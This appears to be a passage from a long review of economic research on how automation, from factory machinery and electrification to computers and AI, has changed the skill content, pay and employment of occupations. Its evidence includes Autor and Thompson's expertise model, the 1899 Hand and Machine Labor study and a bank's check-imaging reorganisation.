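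The main test covers 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's expertise, through tasks removed or added, went with a rise in pay of 17.5 log points relative to other occupations in the same broad group. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall in employment of about 5 per cent. But 10 per cent more tasks went with pay 3.3 log points higher and employment about 14 per cent higher. Autor and Thompson conclude that extra tasks act like a rise in demand for workers, which raises both pay and employment, while extra expertise acts like a fall in the supply of workers, which raises pay but reduces employment.

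These coefficients translate into small predicted effects because average expertise changed little within broad groups of occupations. Of the twelve groups, clerical and administrative work had the largest average rise, only about 0.12 standard deviations over the whole period. At 17.5 log points per standard deviation, that predicts a pay rise of about 2 log points in 38 years. Expertise changed more in individual occupations, but these changes alone account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and less than 3 per cent of the variation in employment growth. Noise in the measure of expertise would lower these figures, so the true influence may be greater. On the present evidence, changes in expertise help to explain the direction in which an occupation's pay and employment changed, but most of the change had other causes.

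### Objections to the evidence

Word rarity is a rough measure of expertise, and some scores are odd. Dental assistants rank well above computer scientists, though they earn less than half as much. Putting a pass or fail sticker on a car after its inspection scores higher than creating web-based tools for bioinformatics. Autor and Thompson discuss several such failures themselves. A physicist's task of devising procedures to test materials scores low because the description uses ordinary words. Among managers, higher scores go with slightly lower pay, apparently because descriptions of executive work are vague.

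They suspect that errors of this kind matter less when they compare an occupation with its own past, since a vague description in 1977 is likely to be vague in 2018 too. That is reasonable for old vocabulary, but less so for new vocabulary. The word frequencies come from texts of the 1980s, when much of today's office software did not exist, so a modern description could look more expert merely because it mentions that software. Matching tasks across four decades also causes problems. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into a computer. The method records one task removed and another added, although this is arguably the same task with a new tool.

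Tasks can also leave an occupation for reasons other than automation, such as competition from imports or a manager's decision to move work elsewhere. Autor and Thompson address this by focusing on routine tasks, which computers were best suited to take over. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to classify the tasks, and agreed with its classification in 89 of the 100 cases they checked. Routine tasks made up 66 per cent of the tasks that disappeared and 17 per cent of the new ones. They then calculated how much each occupation's average expertise would have changed if all its 1977 routine tasks had disappeared, and tested whether these predictions matched actual changes in pay.

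As predicted, relative pay rose in occupations where losing the routine tasks would have left a more expert job and fell where it would have left a less expert one, with a difference of about 5 log points for each standard deviation of predicted change. This also helps explain the old puzzle of why employment in routine occupations shrank with the spread of computers while pay in many of them held up. Because the prediction uses only job descriptions from 1977, later events cannot have shaped it, which makes it better evidence about automation than the simpler comparison. It still depends on the assumption that, without computers, pay in the two sets of occupations would have grown at similar rates.

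The employment result is less robust. In the routine-task test, predicted expertise has a detectable effect on employment only when the researchers leave out four occupations that shrank dramatically: lathe and milling machine operatives, textile machine operators, office machine operators and telephone operators. They exclude them because the model assumes that every job keeps some tasks no machine can do, which seems untrue of these four. Typists, bank tellers and postal carriers also drop out, because the classifier labeled all their 1977 tasks as routine, which left no tasks to average. The exclusions are defensible, but they limit the result to occupations that survived automation. It doesn't cover telephone operators, for example, because automatic switchboards eliminated nearly all of their jobs.

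The number of accounting clerks might also have fallen because businesses need only so much bookkeeping. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) stresses that technology creates jobs when lower prices lead customers to buy much more, and destroys jobs when customers do not. Autor and Thompson assume that demand always responds strongly enough, but acknowledge saturated demand as a plausible alternative. Saturated demand could still be consistent with the clerks' higher pay. Falling demand normally pushes pay down, but if firms laid off their least skilled clerks first, average pay would rise even if none of the remaining clerks got a raise.

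An occupation's average wage can change because the job pays the same kind of worker differently or because different kinds of workers do it. Autor and Thompson tried to separate these two effects. Both seemed to play a part, but the estimates were too imprecise to say how much each contributed. For example, people who worked as inventory clerks in 1980 may have taken pay cuts, or they may have moved on and been replaced by lower-paid workers.

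### When a task gets easier but stays with the worker

Downey (2015), in *Partial Automation*, argues that technology often simplifies a task without taking it over completely, so that a less skilled and lower-paid person can do it. Developing photographs once meant controlling the light in a darkroom, mixing chemicals and handling complicated projectors. Digital processing is much simpler but still needs a person to do it.

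In the toy example, this is like turning the task rated 6 into a task rated 2. The four tasks are now rated 1, 2, 3 and 2, so the average falls to 2 and the entry bar to 3, just as if a machine had taken over the hardest task. But here the worker still does that task, and may feel that the job is much the same.

Downey gives three examples from the United States: photographic process workers, statistical clerks, and the clerks who keep track of materials and production. Between 1983 and 2002, each occupation kept or increased its share of employment, while the fraction of its workers in the bottom fifth of the wage distribution nearly tripled. Low pay does not prove low skill, but if technology had simply replaced people, these occupations' share of employment would probably have fallen.

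Industry figures support this. Downey identified 26 industries in which most people worked in middle-wage occupations in 1990. By 2006 those occupations made up a smaller share of jobs within the industries, but the industries' share of national employment had grown by 15 per cent. Average pay had fallen relative to other industries, and most of the fall matched changes in the workers' age, education and similar characteristics. Much of the fall therefore seems to reflect a change in who was doing the work.

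If a simplified task still needs a worker, the price of automation includes that worker's wage. A low minimum wage should therefore speed up this kind of automation, although people usually argue that a high minimum wage drives firms to buy machines. In *Partial automation and the technology-enabled deskilling of routine jobs*, Downey (2021) compared American states with different minimum wages, and industries that differed in how useful computers were to low-wage workers. The estimates implied that, in the average industry, a one-dollar cut in the minimum wage raised the use of technology by 30 per cent through this effect. Technology use was measured indirectly, by the number of IT workers a business employed. Downey repeated the test with differences in the minimum wage that arose from differences in local prices, and again found that a low minimum wage increased the automation of routine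 jobs.

Autor and Thompson's test of the expertise model does not detect when a task becomes simpler. They count only tasks that disappeared or appeared, and deliberately ignore changes in how the two sources word a task that stayed. A darkroom technician and a digital technician may both "process photographs", and if the descriptions match, the task counts as unchanged. The test may therefore miss a good deal of deskilling in jobs whose task lists look stable.

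Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, apply a similar idea to AI. In their model, AI can make people more productive at a task, take it over, or lower the skill it requires. In every scenario they examine, from slow progress to rapid, AI raises average wages and narrows wage gaps. The gaps narrow mainly because simpler tasks let less skilled workers compete for jobs that had been closed to them. The costs of adopting AI fall most heavily on those same workers, which reduces the effect but doesn't cancel it. These results depend on how accurately the model estimates the skills that tasks require. Wage gaps could also narrow while workers whose skills had protected them from competition lose out.

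### When skill stops paying in routine jobs

Danieli (2026) makes a related point about wage gaps in *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, starting with cashiers, who no longer need arithmetic because the till does the sums. Cashiers who are quick with numbers still have that skill, but it no longer gives them an advantage in pay over other cashiers.

Danieli divides work into manual, routine and abstract occupations. More skilled workers earn more in all three, but skill originally raised pay least in manual work and most in abstract work. People with middling skill could therefore earn more in routine jobs than in the other two kinds. In the model, new technology makes every routine worker more productive but helps the less skilled most. The pay of the most skilled routine workers then falls relative to everyone else's, and some leave for abstract work.

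To test this, Danieli used a survey that tracked Americans' pay from 1980 to 2017. Danieli estimated each person's general skill from their pay in different years, allowing the reward for that skill to vary by type of occupation and over time. The reward halved in routine occupations between 1987 and 2017, fell less in abstract work and stayed roughly level in manual work. The trend in routine work comes almost entirely from people who stayed in it, so a change in who held the jobs, which can shift occupational averages, cannot easily explain it.

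The workforce also changed. In the early 1980s, routine workers were close to the national average in skill, but by 2015 they were less skilled than manual workers, mainly because different people were taking the jobs. Almost half of the middle-skilled people who entered work in the early 1980s went into routine occupations, compared with about a third after 2010. Danieli does not claim to show that technology caused any of these changes, but cites Gaggl and Wright (2017), who found that new technology narrowed the pay gaps among routine workers within firms.

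Danieli also gives a reason why the average difficulty of a job's tasks matters. In one version of the model, workers spend the time that automation saves on the rest of their job. Skill then becomes less valuable if the automated task needed more skill than the job's average task, and more valuable if it needed less. The average matters here because more skilled workers produce more. In Autor and Thompson's formal model, everyone skilled enough to enter the occupation is equally productive, so only the hardest task matters.

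The two models differ on what happens to employment when a job becomes easier. Autor and Thompson treat the output of different occupations as substitutes, so an easier occupation can grow as customers shift their spending towards what has become cheaper. Danieli treats them as complements, so a shop that gets faster tills needs fewer cashiers unless it also has more to sell. Inventory clerks fit the first assumption, but routine occupations as a whole have lost employment for decades, which fits the second better.

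The findings on office work conflict more sharply. Autor and Thompson find that expertise rose more in clerical and administrative occupations than in any other group. Danieli finds an especially steep fall in the reward for skill among administrative workers, who by the end of the period were among the least skilled in the economy. Both could be right, because one measure describes tasks and the other describes people relative to their contemporaries. Clerical workers became better educated between 1980 and 2018, for instance, but other workers' education rose slightly faster. New software may also have filled the job descriptions with specialist words while making the work easier. In that case, accounting clerks would be an exception among office workers, and their rising pay would be a poor guide to how computers affected the rest.

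## What did mechanisation and computers do to the mix of skills?

Between 1850 and 1910, American factories replaced many craftsmen with less skilled machine operatives, while the share of managers, professionals and clerks in the country's workforce grew. Electricity and then computers changed the mix again. The expertise model explains why automation can make one occupation more skilled and another less, but the effect on a whole economy also depends on how many people move between kinds of work.

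### Hand and machine labour in the 1890s

The most detailed evidence on what factories did to particular tasks comes from *Hand and Machine Labor*, a study the US Department of Labor published in 1899. In the early 1890s, Congress had told the Commissioner of Labor to compare hand work with machine work. The Commissioner's agents went to the most modern factories they could find and recorded each operation in making a precisely specified product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes. They then collected the same details for the old hand method, about a quarter of them from workshops that still used it and the rest from people they tracked down who had once done the work by hand. For each operation, the study lists the worker's job title, the time taken and any use of power, and it matches the factory's operations with the workshop's.

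In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) compared 4,398 matched operations from 550 manufactured products. They sorted the job titles into four skill levels and counted an operation as deskilled if less skilled workers did a larger share of it in the factory than in the workshop. By this measure, 35.7 per cent of operations were deskilled. In most of these, skilled workers did the whole operation in the workshop and none of it in the factory.

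Steam power is a likely explanation for the time saved, because 55 per cent of the factory operations used powered machinery and nearly all the power came from steam. But a simple comparison of powered and unpowered operations could be misleading, because factory owners chose which operations to power and probably chose those where they expected to save the most time. To get round this, Atack and colleagues used the verbs in the study's descriptions of the work. A member of the team who knew the history of technology sorted the verbs, without consulting the study, by whether anyone in the world could have mechanised such an activity by the end of the century. "Cutting", "sewing" and "stitching" counted as mechanisable, while "making", "overseeing" and "marking" did not. Operations with a mechanisable verb were over 30 percentage points more likely to use power, and individual owners had no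 influence on how the verbs were sorted.

Using this difference, the researchers estimated that power raised the chance of deskilling by 10.1 percentage points. Since 55.3 per cent of operations used power, power accounts for 5.6 (0.101 × 55.3) of the 35.7 points, or about 16 per cent of the deskilling. The method works only if the verb affects skill through power alone. That is doubtful for "overseeing", which probably needs a skilled person with or without steam. But this flaw would make the estimate of power's effect too high, so it does not weaken the conclusion that steam caused only a small part of the deskilling.

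The division of labour seems to have mattered more. On average, a worker in a hand shop performed 49 per cent of the operations needed to make a product, compared with 9 per cent in a factory. When Atack and colleagues added this difference to their analysis, along with the size of the production run and a few other factors, the difference accounted for about 46 per cent of the deskilling and power for only 8 per cent. They do not claim that the 46 per cent is a causal effect, because they had no equivalent of the verbs for the division of labour. Still, steam cannot explain the loss of skill in operations that factories did without power. Less skilled workers completely replaced skilled ones in 25 per cent of these operations, compared with 34 per cent of the powered ones.

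Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, studied census returns from manufacturers between 1850 and 1880. They found that steam-powered firms employed more women and children, whom they treat as less skilled on average than men, because those firms were larger. Among firms of the same size, those with steam employed slightly fewer women and children, perhaps because steam engines needed skilled people to install and maintain them.

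These findings support Babbage and Braverman, who both thought employers could spend less on skilled labour simply by dividing up the work. They do not test Braverman's further claim that employers also wanted control. Atack and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which better transport opened larger markets, which made a finer division of labour profitable.

The 36 per cent figure probably overstates deskilling in manufacturing as a whole, because the agents compared the most advanced factories with the most old-fashioned workshops. It also relies on job titles. The researchers classified these using a scheme based on the work of Alba Edwards, whose "semi-skilled" label for machine workers Braverman had criticised. "Machine hand", the most common title in the study, counts as semi-skilled however long the machine took to master. The comparison also leaves out nearly all office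 staff and the operations that existed only in factories. It is good evidence that factories used less-skilled workers for the same operations, but it doesn't show how much new skilled work they created.

### Less skilled factories in a more skilled economy

Katz and Margo used the population census to find out what happened to the workforce as a whole. Their figures cover everyone in the labour force aged ten and over, including enslaved people in 1850.

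| Sector | Kind of work | 1850 (%) | 1880 (%) | 1910 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | White-collar workers | 3.1 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Manufacturing | Artisans | 39.4 | 29.2 | 22.8 |
| Manufacturing | Operatives and labourers | 57.5 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Whole economy | High skill (professionals, technicians, managers) | 5.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| Whole economy | Middle skill (artisans, farmers, clerks, sales staff) | 37.1 | 37.8 | 38.0 |
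| Whole economy | Low skill (operatives, labourers, service workers, farm labourers) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 51.8 |

Manufacturing hollowed out, meaning that the share of middle-skill jobs fell while the shares of high-skill and low-skill jobs rose. The economy as a whole did not follow this pattern. In 1850, low-skill workers made up 57.5 per cent of the workforce both in manufacturing and overall. By 1910, their share had risen to 65.4 per cent in manufacturing but fallen to 51.8 per cent overall.

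The difference comes from agriculture. Farm labourers fell from 28.8 to 13.9 per cent of all workers, while operatives, labourers and service workers outside farming rose from 28.7 to 37.9 per cent, too little to offset the fall.

An invented economy of 100 workers makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Kind of work | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: operatives | 4 | 11 |
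| Manufacturing: artisans | 15 | 12 |
| Manufacturing: managers and clerks | 1 | 7 |
| Elsewhere: farm labourers | 60 | 35 |
| Elsewhere: farmers, shopkeepers, teachers and others with more skill | 20 | 35 |

In manufacturing, low-skill workers rise from 4 of 20 workers (20 per cent) to 11 of 30 (37 per cent). In the whole economy, their number falls from 64 to 46, because farms lose 25 labouring jobs and factories add only 7 operatives.

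This does not prove that the artisans gained. Three of their fifteen jobs have disappeared, but the table would be the same whether those three artisans became managers, became operatives or retired. It would also be the same if all the new managers and clerks were farmers' children. The real figures have the same limitation, because the census shares count jobs at each date and do not follow individuals. Most people also work for less than the sixty years that the figures cover.

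The share of American workers who were artisans barely changed, from 11.6 per cent in 1850 to 11.9 per cent in 1910, partly because growing cities needed builders. But building jobs such as bricklaying were little help to middle-aged artisans from other trades, such as shoemakers.

The overall upgrading also depends on how one ranks farm labourers. Braverman thought that many of them had mastered a broad craft. If they counted as middle-skill workers, the low-skill share would have risen from 28.7 to 37.9 per cent, and the whole economy would have hollowed out as manufacturing did. Katz and Margo rank them low partly because they earned about as much as unskilled labourers in the same locality. That is a fair reason to group them by pay, but pay is an uncertain guide to skill. High-skill work grew under either ranking.

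Wages help to show whether employers wanted more educated workers or just had more of them to choose from. Katz and Margo used pay records for civilians hired by US army forts. Clerks earned 1.89 times as much as common labourers in the 1820s and 2.24 times as much in the 1870s, even though white-collar workers were becoming more plentiful, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Artisans earned a little under twice as much as labourers in both decades. But the forts' artisans included workers such as masons, so their steady pay is weak evidence about the trades that factories took over.

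### Electricity and continuous production

Economists have long noticed that modern machinery and educated workers tend to go together. In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, Goldin and Katz (1998) argue that this pattern began in manufacturing only in the early twentieth century, and they explain the change by dividing production into two stages. Skilled workers install and maintain the machines in the first stage, and less skilled workers use them to make the product in the second. A new technology's effect on the demand for skill depends on how many workers it needs at each stage.

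A mid-nineteenth-century factory needed many operatives for each mechanic. Towards the end of the century, manufacturers began to make products such as flour, soap and paper by continuous-process methods, which needed far fewer operatives per mechanic. The Bonsack machine, for example, made cigarettes with hardly any handling, but machinists had to keep it running. Electric motors reinforced the change by taking over much of the hauling and conveying that labourers had done.

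In car-making, technology first reduced the share of skilled work and later raised it. Craftsmen assembled the first cars by fitting each piece by hand. Interchangeable parts and then the assembly line, which Ford introduced in 1913, allowed less skilled workers to assemble cars. Much later, robots replaced many of those workers, and skilled machine crews did a larger share of the remaining work.

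Goldin and Katz found that industries with more capital per worker between 1909 and 1929 paid their production workers more and employed better-educated blue-collar workers in 1940. The same was true of industries that drew more of their power from purchased electricity. Industries that added more capital between 1909 and 1919 also came to spend a larger share of their wages on white-collar staff. These findings fit the theory, but prosperous industries may have been able to afford both new machines and better-educated workers. The education data also come later than the capital data, because the census first collected them nationally in 1940.

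*Taking technology to task* (Gray, 2013) compared American states that electrified their factories at different speeds, using mid-century government ratings of what each occupation required. Electrification increased the demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual ones. But it reduced the demand for jobs that relied on dexterity, which were in the middle of the skill range, so manufacturing hollowed out again. In slides with the same title, Gray (2012) gives the example of Illinois, where the average manufacturing worker had a craftsman's level of skill in 1880 and, the estimates imply, an operative's by 1940.

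Gray concludes that electrification favoured skill in manufacturing as a whole but worked against it on the factory floor. Goldin and Katz, however, found better-educated workers on the floor of the most electrified industries. The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured skill differently. A high-school graduate who minded a papermaking machine would count as skilled by years of schooling, but perhaps not by a rating of manual dexterity.

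Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019), in *People and Machines*, used immigration to work out when machines became more useful alongside skilled workers than less skilled ones. If machines are most useful alongside skilled people, manufacturers should invest more where skilled people become plentiful. Immigrants tended to settle near earlier arrivals from the same country, so the researchers could use old settlement patterns to predict how migration would change the ratio of literate to illiterate people in each county. Until about 1890, a rise in this ratio led manufacturers to use less capital per dollar of output, which suggests that machines suited less skilled workers better, but after that it led them to use more.

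The direction of the change is clearer than its date. The two periods differ reliably when the researchers divide them at 1890 but not at 1880. They also found no sign that the change was stronger in the mass-production industries, which fits poorly with Goldin and Katz's explanation. Literacy is also a crude measure of skill. About 85 per cent of manufacturing workers were literate, so the method puts most artisans in the same group as managers and cannot detect hollowing out.

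The newer technology also reduced the effect of immigration on pay. In simulations by Lafortune and colleagues, the illiterate immigrants who arrived after 1897 lowered the relative wages of illiterate workers by at most 7 per cent, because manufacturers could employ them in place of some machinery. With the earlier technology, the fall would have been as much as 35 per cent.

### Computers, within occupations and between them

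For most of the twentieth century, the American workforce moved towards more skilled occupations. In Katz and Margo's figures, high-skill jobs rose from 12.4 per cent of employment in 1920 to 27.8 per cent in 1980, while low-skill jobs fell from 44.1 to 32.9 per cent. Middle-skill jobs fell only slightly over those years, from 43.6 to 39.3 per cent, but then dropped to 31.6 per cent by 2010. Katz and Margo describe the period since 1980 as one of hollowing out, though in these broad groups the low-skill share kept falling until 2000 and rose only in the following decade, when in-person services grew quickly.

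Most economists now start from the explanation that Autor, Levy and Murnane proposed in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Computers replace people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, but help people whose work involves solving unfamiliar problems or persuading others. They have little direct effect on work such as cleaning offices. Because many routine tasks belonged to middle-paid jobs in offices and factories, later researchers used this theory to explain why such jobs were declining.

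Census data on the share of workers in each occupation show movement between occupations but not changes within them. Autor, Levy and Murnane looked for both kinds of change by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. They calculated that shifts in tasks could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and that changes within occupations accounted for almost half of the explained growth. The second figure is less reliable because the 1991 edition was only partly revised.

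West German surveys are better suited to measuring change within occupations, because workers described what they did in their jobs in several survey rounds between 1979 and 1999. Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands*, found that occupations had come to require more complex skills, and that the change was greatest where computers had spread fastest. Changes in the work done within occupations accounted for about 36 per cent of the rise in the education of the workforce. This is strong evidence that an occupation can come to require more skill while keeping the same name. But each round used a different sample of workers, so the surveys cannot show how far people already in an occupation learned the harder work and how far employers recruited others to do it.

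In *Estimating the Nature of Technological Change*, Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues (2022) reverse the question that Autor, Levy and Murnane asked. They ask which changes in technology would best explain both where people moved and how their occupations changed, rather than whether routine work predicts falling employment. They conclude that finger dexterity became much more productive while abstract skill lagged behind. A related paper, *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016*, finds that the productivity of routine cognitive skill also grew quickly, while that of social skill grew slowly.

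On this account, technology can reduce the use of a skill by making it more productive. An electric typewriter lets a typist produce more pages in an hour, so an office that needs a fixed number of pages needs fewer typists, even though people still do all the typing. The typists who leave may then move into work where output per hour has grown little.

Deming (2017) found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* that the share of the American labour force in jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. The share in jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming's explanation is that social skills make it easier for colleagues to trade tasks, so that each can concentrate on what they do best. A worker who responded to the spread of computers by becoming more technical,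 but no better at working with others, would therefore have been moving into a shrinking part of the job market.

Demand for the most educated workers may not have kept growing either. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that American demand for cognitive tasks began to fall around 2000. In their account, firms needed many skilled people while they built and organised computer systems, and fewer once the systems were in place. Graduates then took less skilled jobs, pushing less educated workers into even less skilled ones.

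The census figures fit this account loosely. The share of employment in high-skill jobs rose by 5.5 percentage points in the 1980s and 4.3 in the 1990s, but only 1.8 between 2000 and 2010. The share was still rising, though, and the slowdown may partly reflect the deep recession shortly before 2010. If Beaudry, Green and Sand are right, some of the skilled work that a new technology creates lasts only while firms are installing it.

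### Do new low-wage jobs replace routine ones?

Most of these studies record which kinds of work grew and which shrank, without testing whether the growth made up for the loss. Aaronson and Phelan come closer to testing this by studying what happens after the minimum wage rises. A higher minimum makes low-paid workers more expensive, which gives firms a reason to automate, but automating need not reduce the total number of jobs. For example, a café that installs ordering kiosks needs fewer cashiers, but it can use the counter space to make more coffee and may hire people to make it.

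In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (2020), Aaronson and Phelan scored occupations by how routine and how interpersonal their work was, and compared American states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not. Among the lowest-paid occupations between 2010 and 2018, a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced employment by 2.2 per cent within two years in occupations one standard deviation more routine than average. It increased employment by 2.4 per cent in occupations one standard deviation more interpersonal than average, such as restaurant hosts and manicurists, though this estimate is less precise.

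The two effects do not necessarily cancel out, because each is measured for one kind of occupation relative to others. Total employment in the lowest-paid occupations fell by about 1.8 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage. Between 1999 and 2009, the losses in routine jobs were less than half as large, and the researchers found that growth in other low-wage jobs seemed to make up for them. Aaronson and Phelan conclude that growth in interpersonal jobs may no longer be enough to offset the losses in routine jobs.

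That conclusion is tentative. The total loss after 2010 is only weakly significant. When the analysis allows routine occupations to respond differently, the loss shrinks to 1.2 per cent, which could be chance. The total loss almost disappears in data for metropolitan areas, although a separate household survey shows a loss about as large as the one in the state figures. The evidence for the earlier offset is also mixed. When Aaronson and Phelan apply the newer method to 1999–2009, they find essentially no extra growth in interpersonal jobs. They explain that most of the growth in those years was in more cognitive interpersonal jobs, which the newer method combines with more manual ones.

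Aaronson and Phelan also did not observe automation directly, because the United States has no nationally representative figures on what firms spend on it. They inferred it from the kinds of jobs that disappeared. Downey, by contrast, found that a low minimum wage encouraged automation. Both findings could be right, because Downey studied technology that lets low-wage workers take over middle-wage jobs, whereas Aaronson and Phelan studied technology that replaces low-wage workers.

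The offset also differed by race. After 2010, gains and losses roughly balanced for White and Asian American workers. For all other workers, most of whom were Black, a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in the lowest-paid occupations by 6.4 per cent. These workers were slightly more likely to hold highly routine jobs, but Aaronson and Phelan attribute most of the gap to the groups faring differently in similar kinds of jobs. The losses were largest in states where a measure of racial resentment had risen most, which is consistent with employer discrimination.

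Workers could lose out even when new jobs replaced their old ones. Aaronson and Phelan (2017), in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs*, found that growth in other low-wage work kept the effect on individual workers' employment small, but that wages fell for people who had been doing routine cognitive work, such as cashiers, relative to other workers.

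## When does a new technology make a job more skilled?

In the mid-1990s, a large American bank introduced the same technology on two floors of one building. Managers split a varied job into narrow ones downstairs and merged narrow jobs into a varied one upstairs. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) reconstructed these changes in *Upstairs, Downstairs* from 25 interviews, about ten hours of observation on each floor, and the bank's records. Their study shows managers deciding who would do the tasks that remained after the technology arrived, while studies of whole occupations usually show only which tasks remain.

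The bank, which the researchers call Cabot, received 2.8 million checks a day. Ordinary checks went downstairs to deposit processing. About 3 per cent needed individual attention, for instance because the customer had overdrawn the account or stopped the payment, and went upstairs to exceptions processing. Women with a high-school education held most of the jobs on both floors. The new system photographed every check and used software to read the amounts. Any authorised employee could call up the images on a computer.

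### Downstairs, one job became three

Until then, the main job downstairs had been proof machine operator. An operator might receive several hundred checks from a shop, remove the staples, turn the checks to face the same way, key in each amount and add them up. If the total did not match the deposit slip, the operator had to find out why. The software took over keying the amounts it could read, and the bank divided the remaining work according to a template from the equipment vendor.

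| Task | Who did it in 1998 | Hourly pay | Workers per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing staples, turning checks | Check preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Reading clear amounts | Computer | – | – |
| Reading unclear amounts | Keyer | $10 plus bonus | 15 |
| Finding and correcting errors | Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |

In 1988, it took 67 operators, earning an average of $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars, to process a million checks. Ten years later, it took 53 people.

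Check preparers earned about 5 per cent less than the operators had, for work that most adults could do without training. Image balancers earned about 10 per cent more. They kept the operator's hardest task but had to do it on a screen. The bank gave them 36 hours of classes, then two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. The classes began with computer games to practise using a mouse. Most of the former operators managed the change.

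The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour, the highest pay among the three jobs, for recognising and typing amounts very quickly. But the software was getting better at the same task. By 1999 it could read 57 per cent of checks, and as it improved, the bank needed fewer keyers per million checks.

Average real pay across the three jobs downstairs rose by between 2 and 12 per cent over ten years, depending on how much keyers earned in bonuses. The average would have been $10.27 if no keyer had earned a bonus, and $11.26 if every keyer had earned as much as the best. It includes the three workers in ten whose whole job was now the easiest part of the old one.

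Autor and colleagues describe the change in the downstairs department as favouring skill, because computers replaced high-school graduates and so raised the share of staff with more education, mainly managers. This is true of the department as a whole, but the share would have risen even if nobody's work had become harder.

The bank, not the software, created the check preparer's job by splitting up the operator's job. If the bank had kept that job whole, each operator would have spent less time typing and more time tracing errors, and the work would probably have become harder on average. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank originally kept the tasks together because passing paper between people was slow. Sending an image takes almost no time, so the bank could now pay for each skill separately, as Babbage's pin-makers did.

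### Upstairs, several jobs became one

The bank had originally split exceptions processing among separate groups of clerks. One group compared signatures on large checks, another handled stopped payments and a third dealt with overdrafts, while about 30 people moved boxes of checks between them. One manager said that "people checked their brains at the door." Nearly a third of the staff left every year, which the bank could tolerate because each job was quick to learn.

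The system worked badly when customers who were short of cash wrote several checks and then tried to stop them. A single check could count as an overdraft, a stopped payment and a signature to verify, so three clerks would each search the boxes for it, and each would know only part of the case. The bank sometimes charged the customer two fees by mistake, and when the customer complained, nobody could explain the whole case.

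The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs." Managers asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks proposed dividing the work by customer, so that one person would handle every problem with an account. The bank agreed and gave employees 80 hours of training, half of it in a classroom.

The bank began the reorganisation before the imaging equipment was ready, so its effect can be roughly separated from that of imaging. At the start, 650 workers handled 65,000 exceptions a day. By the end of 1995, after the reorganisation, the same work took 530 workers, and a year later, with imaging, it took 470. The reorganisation therefore saved 120 of the 180 positions, which is how Autor and colleagues estimate that it produced two-thirds of the productivity gain. Measured by exceptions per worker, which rose from 100 a day to 123 and then to 138,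 its share is closer to three-fifths.

Imaging would probably have received more of the credit if it had come before the reorganisation, since both changes reduced the time that clerks spent looking for paper. The bank also might not have reorganised at all without the prospect of imaging. It had not considered doing so in the late 1980s, when the number of checks was already rising. Managers said this was because it was busy absorbing the banks it had bought.

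Real pay also rose upstairs, from a published figure of $10.64 an hour before the change to $13.50 in 1998, both in 1998 dollars. That is an increase of 27 per cent, but its size is uncertain because the two figures may not cover the same people. According to the paper's text, the first figure is from 1993 and covers only the 80 per cent of staff whose jobs did not call for initiative, independence or supervising others, though a table in the same paper dates it to 1994. The second figure is the average for the whole unit. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same researchers, dates the first figure to 1988 and presents both as the pay of lower-level staff.

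None of this is likely to overturn the result. The unit's average pay would have failed to rise since 1993 only if the other fifth of the staff had earned nearly $25 an hour then, more than twice as much as their colleagues. Pay also rose for existing staff, most of whom moved up a pay grade when they completed the training.

To explain why the floors diverged, Autor and colleagues use a theory by the economists Lindbeck and Snower, in which employers combine tasks when doing one helps with another and separate them when it does not. A clerk who has just processed a stopped payment knows to check the same account for a mistaken overdraft, but removing staples does not help a clerk understand why a deposit fails to balance. The theory fits but cannot be the whole explanation, because some banks that adopted imaging kept their exceptions clerks specialised. Cabot's upstairs managers also set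 out to improve the jobs. The researchers expected the market to reward the broader design in the long run but said it was too early to know.

### From the feel of the pulp to figures on a screen

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes pulp and paper mills where operators had worked beside the equipment and judged the pulp by its feel and smell. After computer control moved them to a control room, they had little use for this knowledge and instead had to infer what was happening in the process from figures on a screen.

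Crowston and Bolici summarise the case of one mill where operators who had each run a single function became able to control several. Their jobs required more skill, and they took over some of the managers' work. Zuboff attributed this to "informating", in which a computer that automates a process also records it, and people can use the record to understand and improve the process. But Zuboff also saw that software builds in assumptions about how people should do the work, and that its rules can replace their discretion. If managers do not let operators act on the recorded information, the operators lose their old skill and gain little from the new one.

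The mills are a case of reskilling within a job, because the operators stayed in production but needed a different kind of knowledge. It is harder to say whether the exchange was fair, since a higher skill requirement does not show that every operator who was good at working with pulp learned to work well with numbers.

Valve-making is a closer comparison with the machinist of 1950, whose work at the machine lost skill when numerical control arrived. By the end of the century, valve plants were buying machine tools with far more capable computer controls. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007), in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?*, compared American plants and found that those adopting the new equipment also moved towards customised valves. Operators came to need more technical and problem-solving skill, and the plants introduced new personnel practices to support this. *International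 Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009) reports the same pattern in Britain.

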